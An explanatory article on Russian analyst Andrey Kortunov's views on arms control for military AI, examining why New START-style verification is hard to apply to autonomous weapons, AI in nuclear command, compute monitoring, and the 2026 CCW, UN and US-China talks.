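# Andrey Kortunov on international arms control for military AI

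## Who is Andrey Kortunov, and what has he said about arms control and AI?

Andrey Kortunov is a Russian historian and foreign-policy analyst who ran the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow think tank, for more than a decade. He writes mainly about relations between Russia, the United States and China. Much of that writing is about arms control, the limits that states agree to place on the number, type, deployment or use of weapons, whether by treaty or by political promise. Since 2018 he has argued that the treaties Moscow and Washington built up from the 1970s onwards are coming to an end and that something looser will have to replace them. He included artificial intelligence among the technologies that the looser arrangements would have to cover, but discussed it in only a few sentences in total, in 2018 and 2019.

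Kortunov trained and began his career as a specialist on America. PIR Center's profile, *Andrey Kortunov*, lists internships at the Soviet embassies in London and Washington and at the Soviet mission to the United Nations. He has sat on the advisory board of PIR Center, a Russian research centre, since 2003. From 1982 to 1995 he worked at the Institute for US and Canadian Studies, where his posts included deputy director. He was RIAC's director general from 2011 to 2023 and its academic director from 2023 to 2025. He is still a member of RIAC and writes for newspapers including Izvestia in Russia and Global Times in China.

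RIAC, where Kortunov held the top executive job for twelve years, is close to the Russian state. President Dmitry Medvedev ordered its creation by decree in February 2010, and its founders were the foreign ministry, the education and science ministry, the Russian Academy of Sciences, the Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs and the news agency Interfax. Its president is Igor Ivanov, a former foreign minister.

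He was not a government spokesman either, at least before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In those years RIAC published some blunt criticism of Moscow. *Russia — US*, a 2019 RIAC article by a scholar at IMEMO, an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, argued that Russia's leaders had lost interest in a major missile treaty and that the American withdrawal from it did not go against their interests. Kortunov's own criticism was milder, but he made it under his own name while he was director general. His criticism of Moscow deserves more weight than his criticism of Washington, because it was riskier for someone in his position to write.

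### Terms

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. In the 1970s this meant reconnaissance satellites and a promise not to hide weapons from them. The treaties of 1987 and 1991 added on-site inspections, with long protocols on what inspectors could look at. The last such treaty, New START (2010), limited the deployed strategic nuclear weapons of Russia and the United States. It expired on 5 February 2026.

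Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. The Russian arms-control specialist Vladimir Dvorkin recounts that Moscow and Washington first formally agreed on the concept in June 1990 and defined it as the removal of incentives for a nuclear first strike. This meant, among other things, that neither side's missile defences should be able to prevent the other from retaliating, and that each missile should carry fewer warheads.

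The military uses of AI that matter most for Kortunov's subject are autonomous weapon systems and AI in nuclear command and control. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and systems through which a state warns of attack and orders the use of nuclear weapons. A drone that picks its own targets and a program that sorts early-warning data raise different problems, and an agreement on one would do little about the other. Russian specialists have discussed both. Karasev (2020), for instance, reports that many experts want the theory of strategic stability to include AI and other digital technologies, partly because nuclear command is being digitalised.

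### The texts of 2018 and 2019

On 20 October 2018, President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the 1987 agreement that banned ground-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Five days later, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published Kortunov's response from Moscow. Kortunov (2018) argued in *U.S. Withdrawal From the INF Treaty* that the American and Russian governments could have saved the treaty and that neither had tried hard enough.

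He then described what might follow. Talks between two powers would give way to talks among several, and agreements ratified by parliaments would give way to informal ones. In his view, ratification had become nearly impossible and offered little protection, because a party can leave a binding treaty by completing some simple formalities. He saw no new race in numbers on the horizon, so he expected negotiators to focus on the quality of nuclear arsenals instead. His one example of quality was "the growing use of artificial intelligence".

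The article mentions AI only in that clause. Kortunov is referring to AI in nuclear forces, but he doesn't say whether he means missile guidance, early warning, or command and control. He predicts that diplomats will discuss the subject but doesn't propose what they should agree to.

Kortunov suggested renaming arms control "strategic arms management". It would consist of open lines of communication at several levels and timely exchanges of military doctrines, threat perceptions and plans for developing strategic forces, along with joint work against proliferation and nuclear terrorism. Most of these exchanges are what diplomats call confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misreading without limiting the weapons a state can build.

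Over the following months, Kortunov developed the argument for other audiences. RIAC reported that he lectured on "Peace after the INF Treaty" at the Dialogue of Civilizations (DOC) Research Institute in Berlin on 26 February 2019. Before the treaty formally ended, he also wrote a short piece for the Valdai Discussion Club, a Russian foreign-policy forum, in which he predicted a "dead zone" with little chance of new agreements. He wanted Russia and the United States to keep observing the old limits informally, since neither side's modernisation plans went beyond them. He thought Moscow had to move first because it could exploit the end of the INF Treaty more easily than Washington could.

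Kortunov made his clearest statement on AI in June 2019, again for Valdai. In *Is There Life After Arms Control Death?*, Kortunov (2019) offered some rules for living without the old treaties. He put preventing nuclear war ahead of disarmament, and he warned that terrorist groups would come to matter more than hostile states because deterrence does not work on them. Another of his rules was that "quality is more dangerous than quantity". He reasoned that Russia and the United States had roughly reached the limits of the race in numbers, while the race in technology had only begun, so there was still time to close off its most dangerous areas. He named AI, the militarisation of space and lethal autonomous weapons. He expected this to require quite different formats, in which "informal norms and codes of conduct may mean more than formalized agreements", and companies and civil society would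 have at least as large a role as states.

This goes well beyond the 2018 clause. He names autonomous weapons as a danger, says there is a window for action, and calls for codes of conduct. But his aim of shutting down a line of weapons development is about as much as arms control has ever attempted. The INF Treaty achieved it for one class of missile with inspectors and a binding text, and codes of conduct are much weaker. Kortunov says they are "obviously" needed and gives no further reason. Perhaps he meant that a treaty between governments would miss the private firms that develop much of the technology. His remark about the private sector suggests this, though he does not draw the connection. He mentions no negotiating forum and does not define the systems he would restrict.

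After the INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019, he combined his earlier arguments in a long paper for the Berlin institute. RIAC's reprint of that paper, *The Post-INF Treaty world*, repeats the AI passage almost word for word. The new material is about arms control in general, and some of it gives reasons missing from the June text. He argued that no agreement with Russia could get through the US Congress. Without ratification, the old style of verification would be impossible, so the parties should look for "maybe more technical ways" to assure each other that they were keeping their word. He attributed the problem to technology moving faster than legislatures, and said it would outlast Trump. Kortunov was writing about nuclear agreements and did not extend these arguments to AI, though they apply to it reasonably well.

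In the same 2019 paper, Kortunov still saw a use for numerical limits on nuclear weapons, while recommending norms for newer technologies. He asked whether New START and the INF Treaty could merge into one agreement with overall ceilings on warheads and launchers. Each side would choose its own mix of long-range, intermediate and tactical weapons under those ceilings, and a lower limit, at a half or a third of the total, would apply to deployed warheads.

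Kortunov declined to judge the American charge that a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, had violated the INF Treaty, writing "I am not a technical expert." He added that Russia bore some responsibility for the treaty's collapse and should have shared more data about the missile. His remarks on AI call for the same caution about technical matters, because they are a diplomatic analyst's view of where weapons technology is heading.

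### RIAC's work on AI

While Kortunov was director general, RIAC published more about AI than he did. Its working paper no. 44, by Karelov, Karlyuk and colleagues (2018), is titled *Международные и социальные последствия использования технологий искусственного интеллекта* ("International and Social Consequences of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies"). Kortunov is not one of its five authors, and the chief editor was Ivanov. RIAC also held a session on AI and global security at OpenTalks.AI, a Russian AI conference.

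RIAC published an article by Vadim Kozyulin that grouped the threats from lethal autonomous weapons, starting with the removal of people from the decision to use force. Much of the international debate concerns this issue, known as "meaningful human control". Kortunov's 2019 passage mentions the same weapons but does not raise the issue of human control. RIAC's publications are evidence of the council's interests but not of Kortunov's own opinion, because a director may well publish work that he disagrees with or has no view on.

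### The columns of 2024

The Chinese newspaper Global Times has a page titled *Andrey Kortunov* that lists 48 of his columns between July 2020 and October 2024. None of the titles mentions AI, though some of the columns may discuss it, and he may have spoken about it elsewhere in those years. The two columns closest to the subject, both from early 2024, are about weapons in space and military spending, and neither mentions AI.

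The space column, "Space development: Star Wars or Star Trek?", appeared on 28 February 2024, after the White House had voiced concern about a Russian anti-satellite weapon. Kortunov called the nuclear side of the story "grossly overrated" and focused on a gap in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in space but not conventional weapons. States have tested anti-satellite weapons without hindrance, and using high-precision lasers to blind even a few satellites could do damage comparable to a direct attack. He proposed multilateral negotiations and pointed to the draft treaty against weapons in space that Russia and China submitted in Geneva in 2008, which they wanted to be comprehensive, legally binding and verifiable.

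This is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 2019, when he listed space alongside AI and autonomous weapons as areas where informal norms might do more than formal agreements. By 2024 an informal norm for space existed. In April 2022 the Biden administration had unilaterally stopped testing missiles that destroy satellites and called on other countries to do the same. Kortunov acknowledged that this might reduce debris, but objected that it didn't limit research, deployment or other kinds of testing, and he asked for something more comprehensive. He may have changed his mind about codes of conduct, or he may have been supporting a Russian and Chinese proposal over an American one. Either way, his later comments on space make his 2019 preference for norms on AI look less settled.

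Kortunov's "US-led arms race could push mankind into the abyss" appeared on 27 April. It begins with figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which put world military spending in 2023 at $2.44 trillion, of which the United States accounted for $916 billion and NATO as a whole for $1.34 trillion, or 55 percent. From these figures he inferred the "undeniable responsibility of the West". The inference is weak because shares of spending show who spends most, not who is driving a race, and he gives no figure for Russia or China.

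Kortunov also argued in the column that an arms race is a cause of mistrust as well as a result of it, and that a world full of ready weapons runs a higher risk of accidental war. He wrote that missiles and submarines then being designed would enter full service in 15 to 20 years, whatever happened in Ukraine or the Middle East in the meantime. He called strategic arms control between Russia and the United States "completely and arguably permanently stalled" and thought only public pressure on leaders could restart it. He had made a similar point in Berlin five years earlier, when he credited the German protest movement of the 1980s with helping to bring about the INF Treaty.

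### Does his emphasis depend on the outlet?

Kortunov has written about the INF Treaty for American, German and Chinese readers, so his accounts can be fairly compared. He faulted both Washington and Moscow in his 2018 piece for Carnegie. He faulted both again in his 2019 piece for the Berlin institute, and was more specific about Russia's share. In Global Times in 2024, he wrote that the Trump administration had ended American participation, listed this among American failings that began with the 2002 withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and did not mention the Russian missile.

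Readership is only part of the explanation, though Global Times does belong to the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper group and takes a hard line on Washington. RIAC put the Berlin paper on its own website, including the admissions about Russia, so in 2019 Kortunov was not keeping one version for foreigners and another for home. The AI passage is also the same in the Valdai and Berlin texts. The Chinese column came five years and a war later, and those years changed what a prominent Russian could comfortably publish and may have changed what he thought. His Izvestia columns, written in Russian for Russians, would be a better test of how far he adjusts to his readers.

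## Can the methods of nuclear arms control be applied to military AI?

Kortunov gave two answers that are not easy to reconcile. In 2018 he argued that Moscow could take the lead in building whatever came next, partly because Russia had strong negotiators and experience in designing and carrying out arms control agreements. This implies that much of that experience would still apply. Eight months later, in June 2019, his article called for "completely different formats of arms control" for AI. Perhaps he thought the diplomatic skills would carry over but not the treaty texts, though he did not say so explicitly.

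Kortunov wrote less about verification. In 2018 he called it an open question whether Moscow or Washington could guarantee compliance with any new agreement while relations were so bad. In 2019 he estimated that verifiable and binding multilateral arrangements for nuclear weapons would probably take several decades to build, and asked whether anyone could safely wait that long. Both remarks concern nuclear weapons, and he does not explain in either article how one state would check another's AI.

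Other analysts disagree about whether the nuclear comparison helps. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, describes one camp that finds it useful for understanding strategic competition and another that thinks it distracts from what is new about AI. A practical way to judge the comparison is to try rewriting the rules of the last nuclear treaty for a weapon that runs on software.

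### What New START counted

New START set three ceilings for each side, which Alexander Yermakov, a researcher at IMEMO, explained for RIAC as the treaty was about to expire. Each country could have up to 700 deployed delivery vehicles (land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers), 800 launchers, whether deployed or not, and 1,550 warheads on the deployed vehicles. Each side could make up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The two also sent each other an average of five or six notifications a day about such things as a missile going on or off combat duty or the location of a bomber.

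These rules worked because the objects were large, few and slow to build. In September 2022 Russia declared 540 deployed delivery vehicles and 1,549 warheads, one warhead below the ceiling. A state can keep its forces that close to a limit only if both sides know exactly what counts toward it. Cheating would also have been slow. Yermakov estimates that putting three warheads on each of roughly 200 American land-based missiles would take well over a year. He thinks that even after the inspections and data exchanges stopped, neither country could easily have exceeded the limits by a militarily significant amount without the other noticing.

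New START was simple because it left a lot out. It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, and did not limit stored warheads, spare missiles or the bombers' cruise missiles. The SALT agreements of the 1970s had restricted new types of missile, but New START let each side modernise freely under the ceilings. So the treaty did little to limit the quality of weapons, which Kortunov expected AI to affect.

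### The same rules for a drone

A small attack drone with a camera, a processor and a radio link can have two modes that differ only in a software setting. In one, an operator picks the target and confirms the attack. In the other, the drone searches an area and attacks whatever its software classifies as a target, which makes it an autonomous weapon system. Suppose two states have 100,000 of these drones each and agree that each may keep 1,000 in the autonomous mode.

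Each state would first have to declare which drones were autonomous. A New START declaration that a missile was in a silo stayed true until somebody moved the missile, but a declaration about a drone would describe a software setting, which the next update could change. If every drone received new software once a month and the owner reported each change, the other side would get more than 3,000 notifications a day.

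The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Vadim Kozyulin, whose work on autonomous weapons RIAC has published, gave a seminar at PIR Center in April 2026 that showed how broadly the term can be applied. Under the heading of difficulties of definition, his slides list the S-400 air-defence system, the Kalibr cruise missile and a torpedo, presumably because each can find or follow a target without further orders. New START's negotiators settled an awkward case with an arbitrary rule that counts each bomber as one warhead. A similar rule for AI would count every drone that could run autonomous software as if it did. Inspectors could check that, but the rule would cover almost the whole fleet.

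An inspector at the drone base would see airframes, cameras and warheads. But a "smart" weapon can look just like a "dumb" one, and its sensors may be visible while its algorithm is not, as Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a similar problem in nuclear inspections. The Soviet SS-20 missile, which the INF Treaty banned, looked identical from outside to the SS-25, which it allowed. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, and any trained expert could repeat the measurement and get the same answer. No comparable instrument exists for AI models, and Fujimoto and Benz think research on reading a model's internal workings is too immature to provide one.

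The owner could hand over the software for inspection. Lamberth and Scharre's most damaging objection is that even if the inspector finds no autonomous mode, the owner can install one after the inspector leaves. That takes minutes, whereas a hidden missile force takes years to build. Lamberth and Scharre discuss two remedies. One is a device on each weapon that alerts inspectors whenever its software changes, but a routine update on the eve of a conflict could then look like a breach. The other is to fix the permitted code in hardware that nobody can rewrite, but an army could not then adapt its drones when the enemy changes its jamming.

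Kozyulin lists electronic warfare and limited radio links among the obstacles to banning autonomous weapons, along with lack of trust and the impossibility of verification. He does not explain in his slides why jamming is an obstacle, but the drone example illustrates it. If jamming cuts off the operator, the drone is useless unless it can operate autonomously. The temptation to switch it to autonomous mode is therefore greatest in wartime, when no inspector will be at the base.

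Most AI comes from private companies that build it for civilian customers, and a program that recognises vehicles for a traffic authority can also help an army find them. Copying also makes AI hard to control. Lamberth and Scharre reported in 2023 that free equivalents of two leading commercial models had appeared after 14 and 15 months, and that a third model, Meta's LLaMA, had leaked. Fujimoto and Benz draw a comparison with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. In biology, as in AI, the technology is mostly dual-use, private firms and governments both matter, and research capacity has spread around the world. They expect verification to be even harder for AI, because software is intangible and changes fast.

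### What inspection gives away

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre quote, described a more general obstacle. A state needs transparency to be sure that its rival is complying, but "transparency might also reveal vulnerabilities" that the state could exploit in an arms race or a war. The problem is worse for software. Counting the warheads on a missile tells an inspector little that would help to shoot it down, but reading a drone's targeting software shows what it mistakes for a tank and how it copes with jamming, and the owner has to assume that the inspector will pass this on to the other side's engineers. Lamberth and Scharre hope for methods that would confirm what a program does without revealing its contents, but they present these as a future possibility.

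Nuclear powers have had the same trouble. According to Yermakov, the final reason Russia suspended New START in 2023 was that it had to report on its bombers while Ukraine was attacking their bases. Daley (2026) describes in *Proving the Negative* how, in early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also be spies. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could tolerate, not the result of a technical calculation. The treaty that the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests.

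Daley argues that with AI, the difficulties make each other worse. Better analysis of monitoring data catches more cheating but also reveals more secrets. If states withhold data to protect themselves, some doubt about compliance remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand still more access.

However, most arms control has never met New START's high standard. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (2026), Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre database at Uppsala University by the kind of oversight they had. Nearly 40 percent had none. Negotiators concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. These figures don't measure compliance, so they don't show how well the unverified agreements worked.

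Lamberth and Scharre cite the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which have no formal inspections, and Washington and Moscow's restraint in deploying anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War, which involved no formal agreement. They argue that legal status made little difference, and that states mostly complied because they feared that rivals would respond in kind. This favours Kortunov's view that informal norms may do more than treaties. But a state can only respond to a breach it has noticed, and although an informal norm avoids the fight over ratification, it does not make a drone's software any easier to check.

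### Limits on use

Several proposals avoid the problem by regulating something easier to see than an algorithm, such as what a weapon does. The protocol on blinding lasers, which Lamberth and Scharre consider a success, bans lasers designed to cause permanent blindness but does not limit laser power. For AI, they suggest rules on how autonomous naval vessels should behave near other ships. A rival could check compliance by watching the vessels, without seeing their code, but would have to trust that the next software update would not change their behaviour.

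There is much less to observe on a battlefield. If the rule is that a person must approve every target, the evidence of compliance is in the attacker's own records. (Russia and the United States removed such a requirement from a UN draft, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Rossiyskaya Gazeta in September 2026.) Human approval can also be a formality. Wan and colleagues describe the American missile strike that destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, in which Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. Citing Military Times, they write that the likely cause was old data in Maven, an AI targeting system, which still listed the school as a military site. People were involved in the decision but in effect deferred to the system, so the strike might have formally complied with a rule requiring human approval.

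Kozyulin would leave the matter largely to each state. He thinks it is impossible to ban autonomous weapons or stop their development, and he sees less need for a ban because he argues that they could follow the laws of war better than people do. He concludes that humans should keep control, "possibly indirect", that each government should decide what form it takes, and that operators must be able to abort an attack. PIR Center (2026) reported him as saying that responsibility for killings lies solely with the people behind the system. A court could use that principle after an attack, but it gives a rival nothing to verify beforehand, because a state that writes its own definition of control can hardly break it. Kozyulin is not an independent source for the claim that machines may make fewer mistakes, since he works at the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy and the claim matches a Russian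 paper for the Geneva talks that he cites.

### A human decision over nuclear launch

The narrowest proposal is a promise that only a human will decide to use nuclear weapons. People usually argue for it with the case of Stanislav Petrov, which Fujimoto and Benz retell. In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles, and Petrov, the officer on duty, broke procedure by reporting a false alarm. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether an automated system would leave room for such disobedience. They add that no method exists for verifying that an advanced model will not make decisions that escalate a war catastrophically, so even the owner of a system cannot fully check it.

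Lamberth and Scharre say that restrictions on AI in nuclear command and control would probably not be observable from outside. Other states would have to rely on a government's promise to follow them and on its leader's self-interest, since a leader who hands the launch decision to a machine gives up a great deal of power. That is a fairly good reason to believe the promise, but it covers only the last step. A president with a few minutes to act on a warning that software has sorted and ranked still makes the decision, but the sorting and ranking have already shaped much of it.

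Dmitry Stefanovich (2025), another IMEMO researcher, writes in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* that the American campaign for such promises ignores the extreme sensitivity of nuclear control systems and looks cynical when the United States wants to use AI in them. He is right about the sensitivity, because no state will open these systems to a rival. The charge of cynicism is weaker, because a military can use AI to process data and still reserve the launch decision for a person. Stefanovich also calls for some transparency about how militaries use decision-support software, including in early warning. That would address the stage that a launch promise leaves out, though he does not say how much a state should reveal.

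### Data centres and chips

Of the available proposals, monitoring the computing power used to train AI looks most like New START. Data centres and their power supplies are large and visible. Daley gives a demanding example in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare them with chip inventories and request access if it found discrepancies. Special hardware could also confirm how a chip had been used without revealing the training method.

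Inspectors could then verify the size and timing of large training runs on known chips. They would have to trust that there were no hidden chips, and they would learn little about what a model was for. Daley's example provides warning but does not cap anything. It also depends on both sides believing that a lead in AI would be temporary, because a country that expected its lead to be decisive would have no reason to join.

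A fixed threshold would also become outdated. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computation needed to reach a given level of image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a system that needed just enough computation to reach the threshold when the treaty was signed would need a sixteenth as much three years later. Running a finished model takes far less computation than training it, so the drone's software could fall below the limit. Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting computation only for military AI, because they hypothesize that computation tracks danger more closely there than in AI generally, and they want research to test this. Even if they are right, a state could train a model in a civilian data centre and then give it to the army.

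### Confidence-building measures

Péczeli (2024) concludes that arms control can manage competition in emerging technologies but not limit their development, and the drone example supports this. The American think tank CNAS (2021) was early in arguing for confidence-building measures on military AI. Lamberth and Scharre propose one such measure for uncrewed vessels, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Like Kozyulin, Stefanovich thinks that abolishing all autonomy in weapons is unrealistic, but he asks more of governments. He wants them to state unilaterally which uses they consider acceptable and which would always lead to rapid escalation. He also suggests shared glossaries so that experts mean the same thing by "artificial intelligence". He concedes that unilateral statements are far from ideal and that a glossary could itself become a problem.

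For hypersonic missiles, Stefanovich is willing to consider actual limits, perhaps starting with ground-launched systems. That makes sense, because inspectors can count missiles.

Each side could verify that a hotline worked, that a notice arrived and that a ship behaved as promised, but it would have to trust the content of the messages. AI weakens that trust, as Fujimoto and Benz explain. After an accident, governments normally ease tensions by presenting evidence of what went wrong. If an AI system caused the accident and its owner cannot explain why or promise that it won't happen again, a hotline call may do little good. Fujimoto and Benz want states to agree on how to communicate about such failures before deploying autonomous weapons.

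One of Kortunov's older suggestions may be more useful than any of these for AI in nuclear command. In 2019, he listed ways to prevent nuclear war without treaties, including that the two sides reduce the readiness of their nuclear missiles and bombers in parallel. He was not writing about AI, but forces that take longer to launch give leaders more time to judge a warning and less reason to leave that judgment to a machine. If the two sides reduced readiness by taking warheads off missiles, inspectors could check the result with the methods of New START.

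## Which states could agree on military AI after the end of New START?

The United States and China have come closest to an agreement. In 2024 their presidents jointly affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. Russia is not part of either arrangement. It has argued against early restrictions in the wider UN talks, and the declaration it signed with the United States and China in November 2026 does not mention AI. For half a century Washington would have raised a problem like this with Moscow first, but the diplomatic channel between them has largely closed.

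### How the US-Russian talks broke down

Moscow and Washington last negotiated at length about strategic weapons in 2020, when they failed to agree on extending New START. Yermakov thinks the treaty would have lapsed without Joe Biden's election victory, which made a five-year extension possible. He calls the Trump team's demands unrealistic and Russia's position flexible. On-site inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. When Washington later pressed to resume them, Moscow refused, citing the war in Ukraine and the flight bans and visa rules that made it hard for Russian inspectors to reach American bases. In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty, and the data exchanges stopped too. Both governments kept saying that they observed the treaty's limits, and neither openly accused the other of exceeding them.

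Russia then offered to carry on in the same way for at least a year, still without inspections or data exchanges. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no American answer, as Liang reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). Washington wanted a new treaty instead. The Finnish analyst Lavikainen, in *Expiration of New START* (2026), thought the Russian offer deserved suspicion, understandably, because the Americans could have checked compliance only with their own intelligence. But the offer was very close to what Kortunov had recommended for the INF Treaty in 2019. It failed even though it needed no vote in Congress, which he had considered a main obstacle.

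Kortunov's explanation of the breakdown dates from 2018 and 2019, before the suspension. He blamed both the lack of effort in the two capitals and the experts in Russia and the West. The experts had assumed for years that arms control could not die, he wrote, so they concentrated on preserving what already existed. In 2018 he warned that losing arms control would affect the whole relationship between the two countries.

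*Nuclear Arms Control Was Eroding Long Before New START's Expiration*, an opinion article in The Moscow Times, puts more of the blame on Moscow than Kortunov does. The newspaper is independent, and Russia has outlawed it as "undesirable". The article faults Washington for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, which it attributes to the needs of the American arms industry, but argues that Russia is now dismantling the system because nuclear threats have become one of the Kremlin's main tools of coercion. For New START, this account is more convincing than Kortunov's. Russia refused to readmit inspectors and stopped sharing data during a war it had started, while Washington's clearest failure, ignoring the offer, came at the end. Kortunov's even division of blame fits the INF Treaty better.

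In a statement when the treaty expired, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia (2026) attributed the suspension partly to the unsatisfactory way the parties had carried out some of the treaty's provisions. The next day, a columnist in Izvestia (2026) blamed Washington outright and expected talks on strategic stability to regain their purpose only after Russia had achieved its goals in Ukraine. If the Kremlin shares this view, a bilateral agreement between Russia and the United States on AI or any other strategic issue will have to wait until the war ends.

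### The Geneva talks

The main forum for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that sets out general principles and leaves particular weapons to separate protocols. Two of its five protocols ban a type of weapon, and the other three restrict the use of one. The parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and set up a group of governmental experts in 2016. They could adopt a sixth protocol that bans some autonomous weapons or restricts their use, but they decide by consensus, so a single government can block it.

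The experts held the last session of a three-year cycle from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to a Washington Post report relayed by the Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026), Russia and the United States effectively blocked work on a legally binding agreement and had several provisions on human control removed from the text. The changes came so fast that smaller delegations could hardly follow them.

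Vadim Kozyulin, the Diplomatic Academy researcher who thinks a ban on autonomous weapons is impossible, defended the two countries in an interview with Lenta.ru. He said some of the experts had tried to add human rights and ethical principles to the document. The two countries, he said, were repairing it by removing value judgements and bringing it into line with existing humanitarian law. "Of course we value human dignity," he said, but asked how anyone could turn it into specific treaty provisions. He expects any agreement to be largely a framework.

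Kozyulin is right that "dignity" is hard to write into a rule for weapons, but humanitarian law already depends on terms that require judgement, such as proportionality, and armies apply them. His argument is also a better explanation for removing ethical language than for removing text on human control, which was the more serious charge.

At their Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for 16–20 November 2026, the parties were to discuss again whether to move from consultations to a formal negotiating mandate or a binding agreement. The experts' mandate runs out in 2026. Renewing it would keep the talks going, but under the consensus rule Russia and the United States would not have to accept anything they rejected in September.

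Kortunov did not connect his 2019 warning about autonomous weapons with the CCW.

### Russia's official position and the UN

In a working paper for UN consultations in June 2026, Russia said it did not object to a dialogue on military AI, but it set conditions that leave little room for limits. The dialogue must be between governments and proceed by consensus. States must first agree on basic terms, including what "AI" means, and Russia calls any discussion of restrictions or bans before then "premature". Exchanges of information must be voluntary. Russia also rules out "arbitrary" international oversight, without explaining what kind it would accept.

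Russia accepts that humans should keep control of military AI but, like Kozyulin, would let each state decide how. It lists methods such as limiting the types of target and the area and duration of an operation, testing systems in realistic conditions, and keeping the ability to intervene and switch systems off. Several of these would make sensible rules. A limit on duration or area, for instance, is specific enough for two states to write down and compare. But Russia presents the methods as national choices rather than commitments.

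The closest thing to a compliance check in the paper is Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Other governments would have to take the state's word for the result because, as Russia points out, the article does not specify how to make this determination or require the state to share what it finds.

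The paper is also inconsistent about reliability. Russia does not want the talks to cover "reliability, explainability and traceability", because it considers these concepts subjective and outside the law. Yet it counts reliability among the advantages of military AI and lists making systems more reliable as one way to keep them under human control.

Russia's choice of forum matters as much as these conditions. Russia calls the CCW expert group the "optimal platform" for substantive work and wants it to continue after 2026. Within the UN itself, it prefers the Disarmament Commission, which can only make recommendations. It opposes taking military AI to the Conference on Disarmament, which is already deadlocked, and opposes creating a new working group because the UN is short of money. Both objections are reasonable, but the remaining bodies either cannot act without Russia's consent or cannot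 make decisions that bind it.

Kortunov's 2019 suggestions for AI differ greatly from this position. He proposed codes of conduct with a large role for companies and civil society, while the Russian government would give non-governmental groups only an advisory role and wants each state to regulate its own private sector. It also rejects the standards of "responsible" use from the REAIM series of international summits, arguing that a small circle of countries wrote them and would impose them on everyone else. Those standards are about the closest existing match for the informal norms Kortunov had in mind.

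Kortunov was also more positive than his government about the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024. In a Global Times column that month, he wrote that the summit could be "an important step in the right direction", whatever reservations one had about its results. In its working paper, Russia lists the summit's main document, the Pact for the Future, among texts that should not serve as a basis for cooperation on AI, because some countries distanced themselves from it or voted against it. Kortunov's remark was about the summit as a whole, so it does not show that he supported the Pact's provisions on AI. He also had modest expectations of the UN. In 2020 he had written that real reform would have to begin in national capitals, not in New York.

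### The United States and China

In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan (2026), Biden's national security adviser at the time, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that this sentence took more than a year to negotiate. He contributed to the agreement and naturally presents it as an achievement, but the long negotiation is also evidence of how little the two sides could agree on.

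Russia was part of the difficulty because, as Sullivan recalls, Moscow had opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies, so Beijing would be separating itself from its partner by agreeing to it with Washington. Kortunov had written in September 2022 that Russia and China "now clearly see eye to eye" on a range of security issues, but on this issue China went ahead without Russia. None of Kortunov's listed Global Times columns discusses the statement, because the last one came out a month earlier.

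Official talks on AI then lapsed. The two governments had held one session in Geneva in May 2024, and they did not agree to resume until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers the gap of more than two years remarkable. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) notes that China has not yet said publicly what it wants from the dialogue and has left the Americans to set much of the agenda.

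Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026 produced something more definite. According to the American account, the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese account also included the sentence "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan, in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), classes these arrangements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they lack verification and enforcement and leave both countries free to build whatever they like.

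She is right about the dialogue and the channel. The 2024 sentence is a little closer to arms control because it concerns how a state may use its weapons, but the two presidents affirmed a need and did not promise any specific action. Neither country can check whether the other is complying with it.

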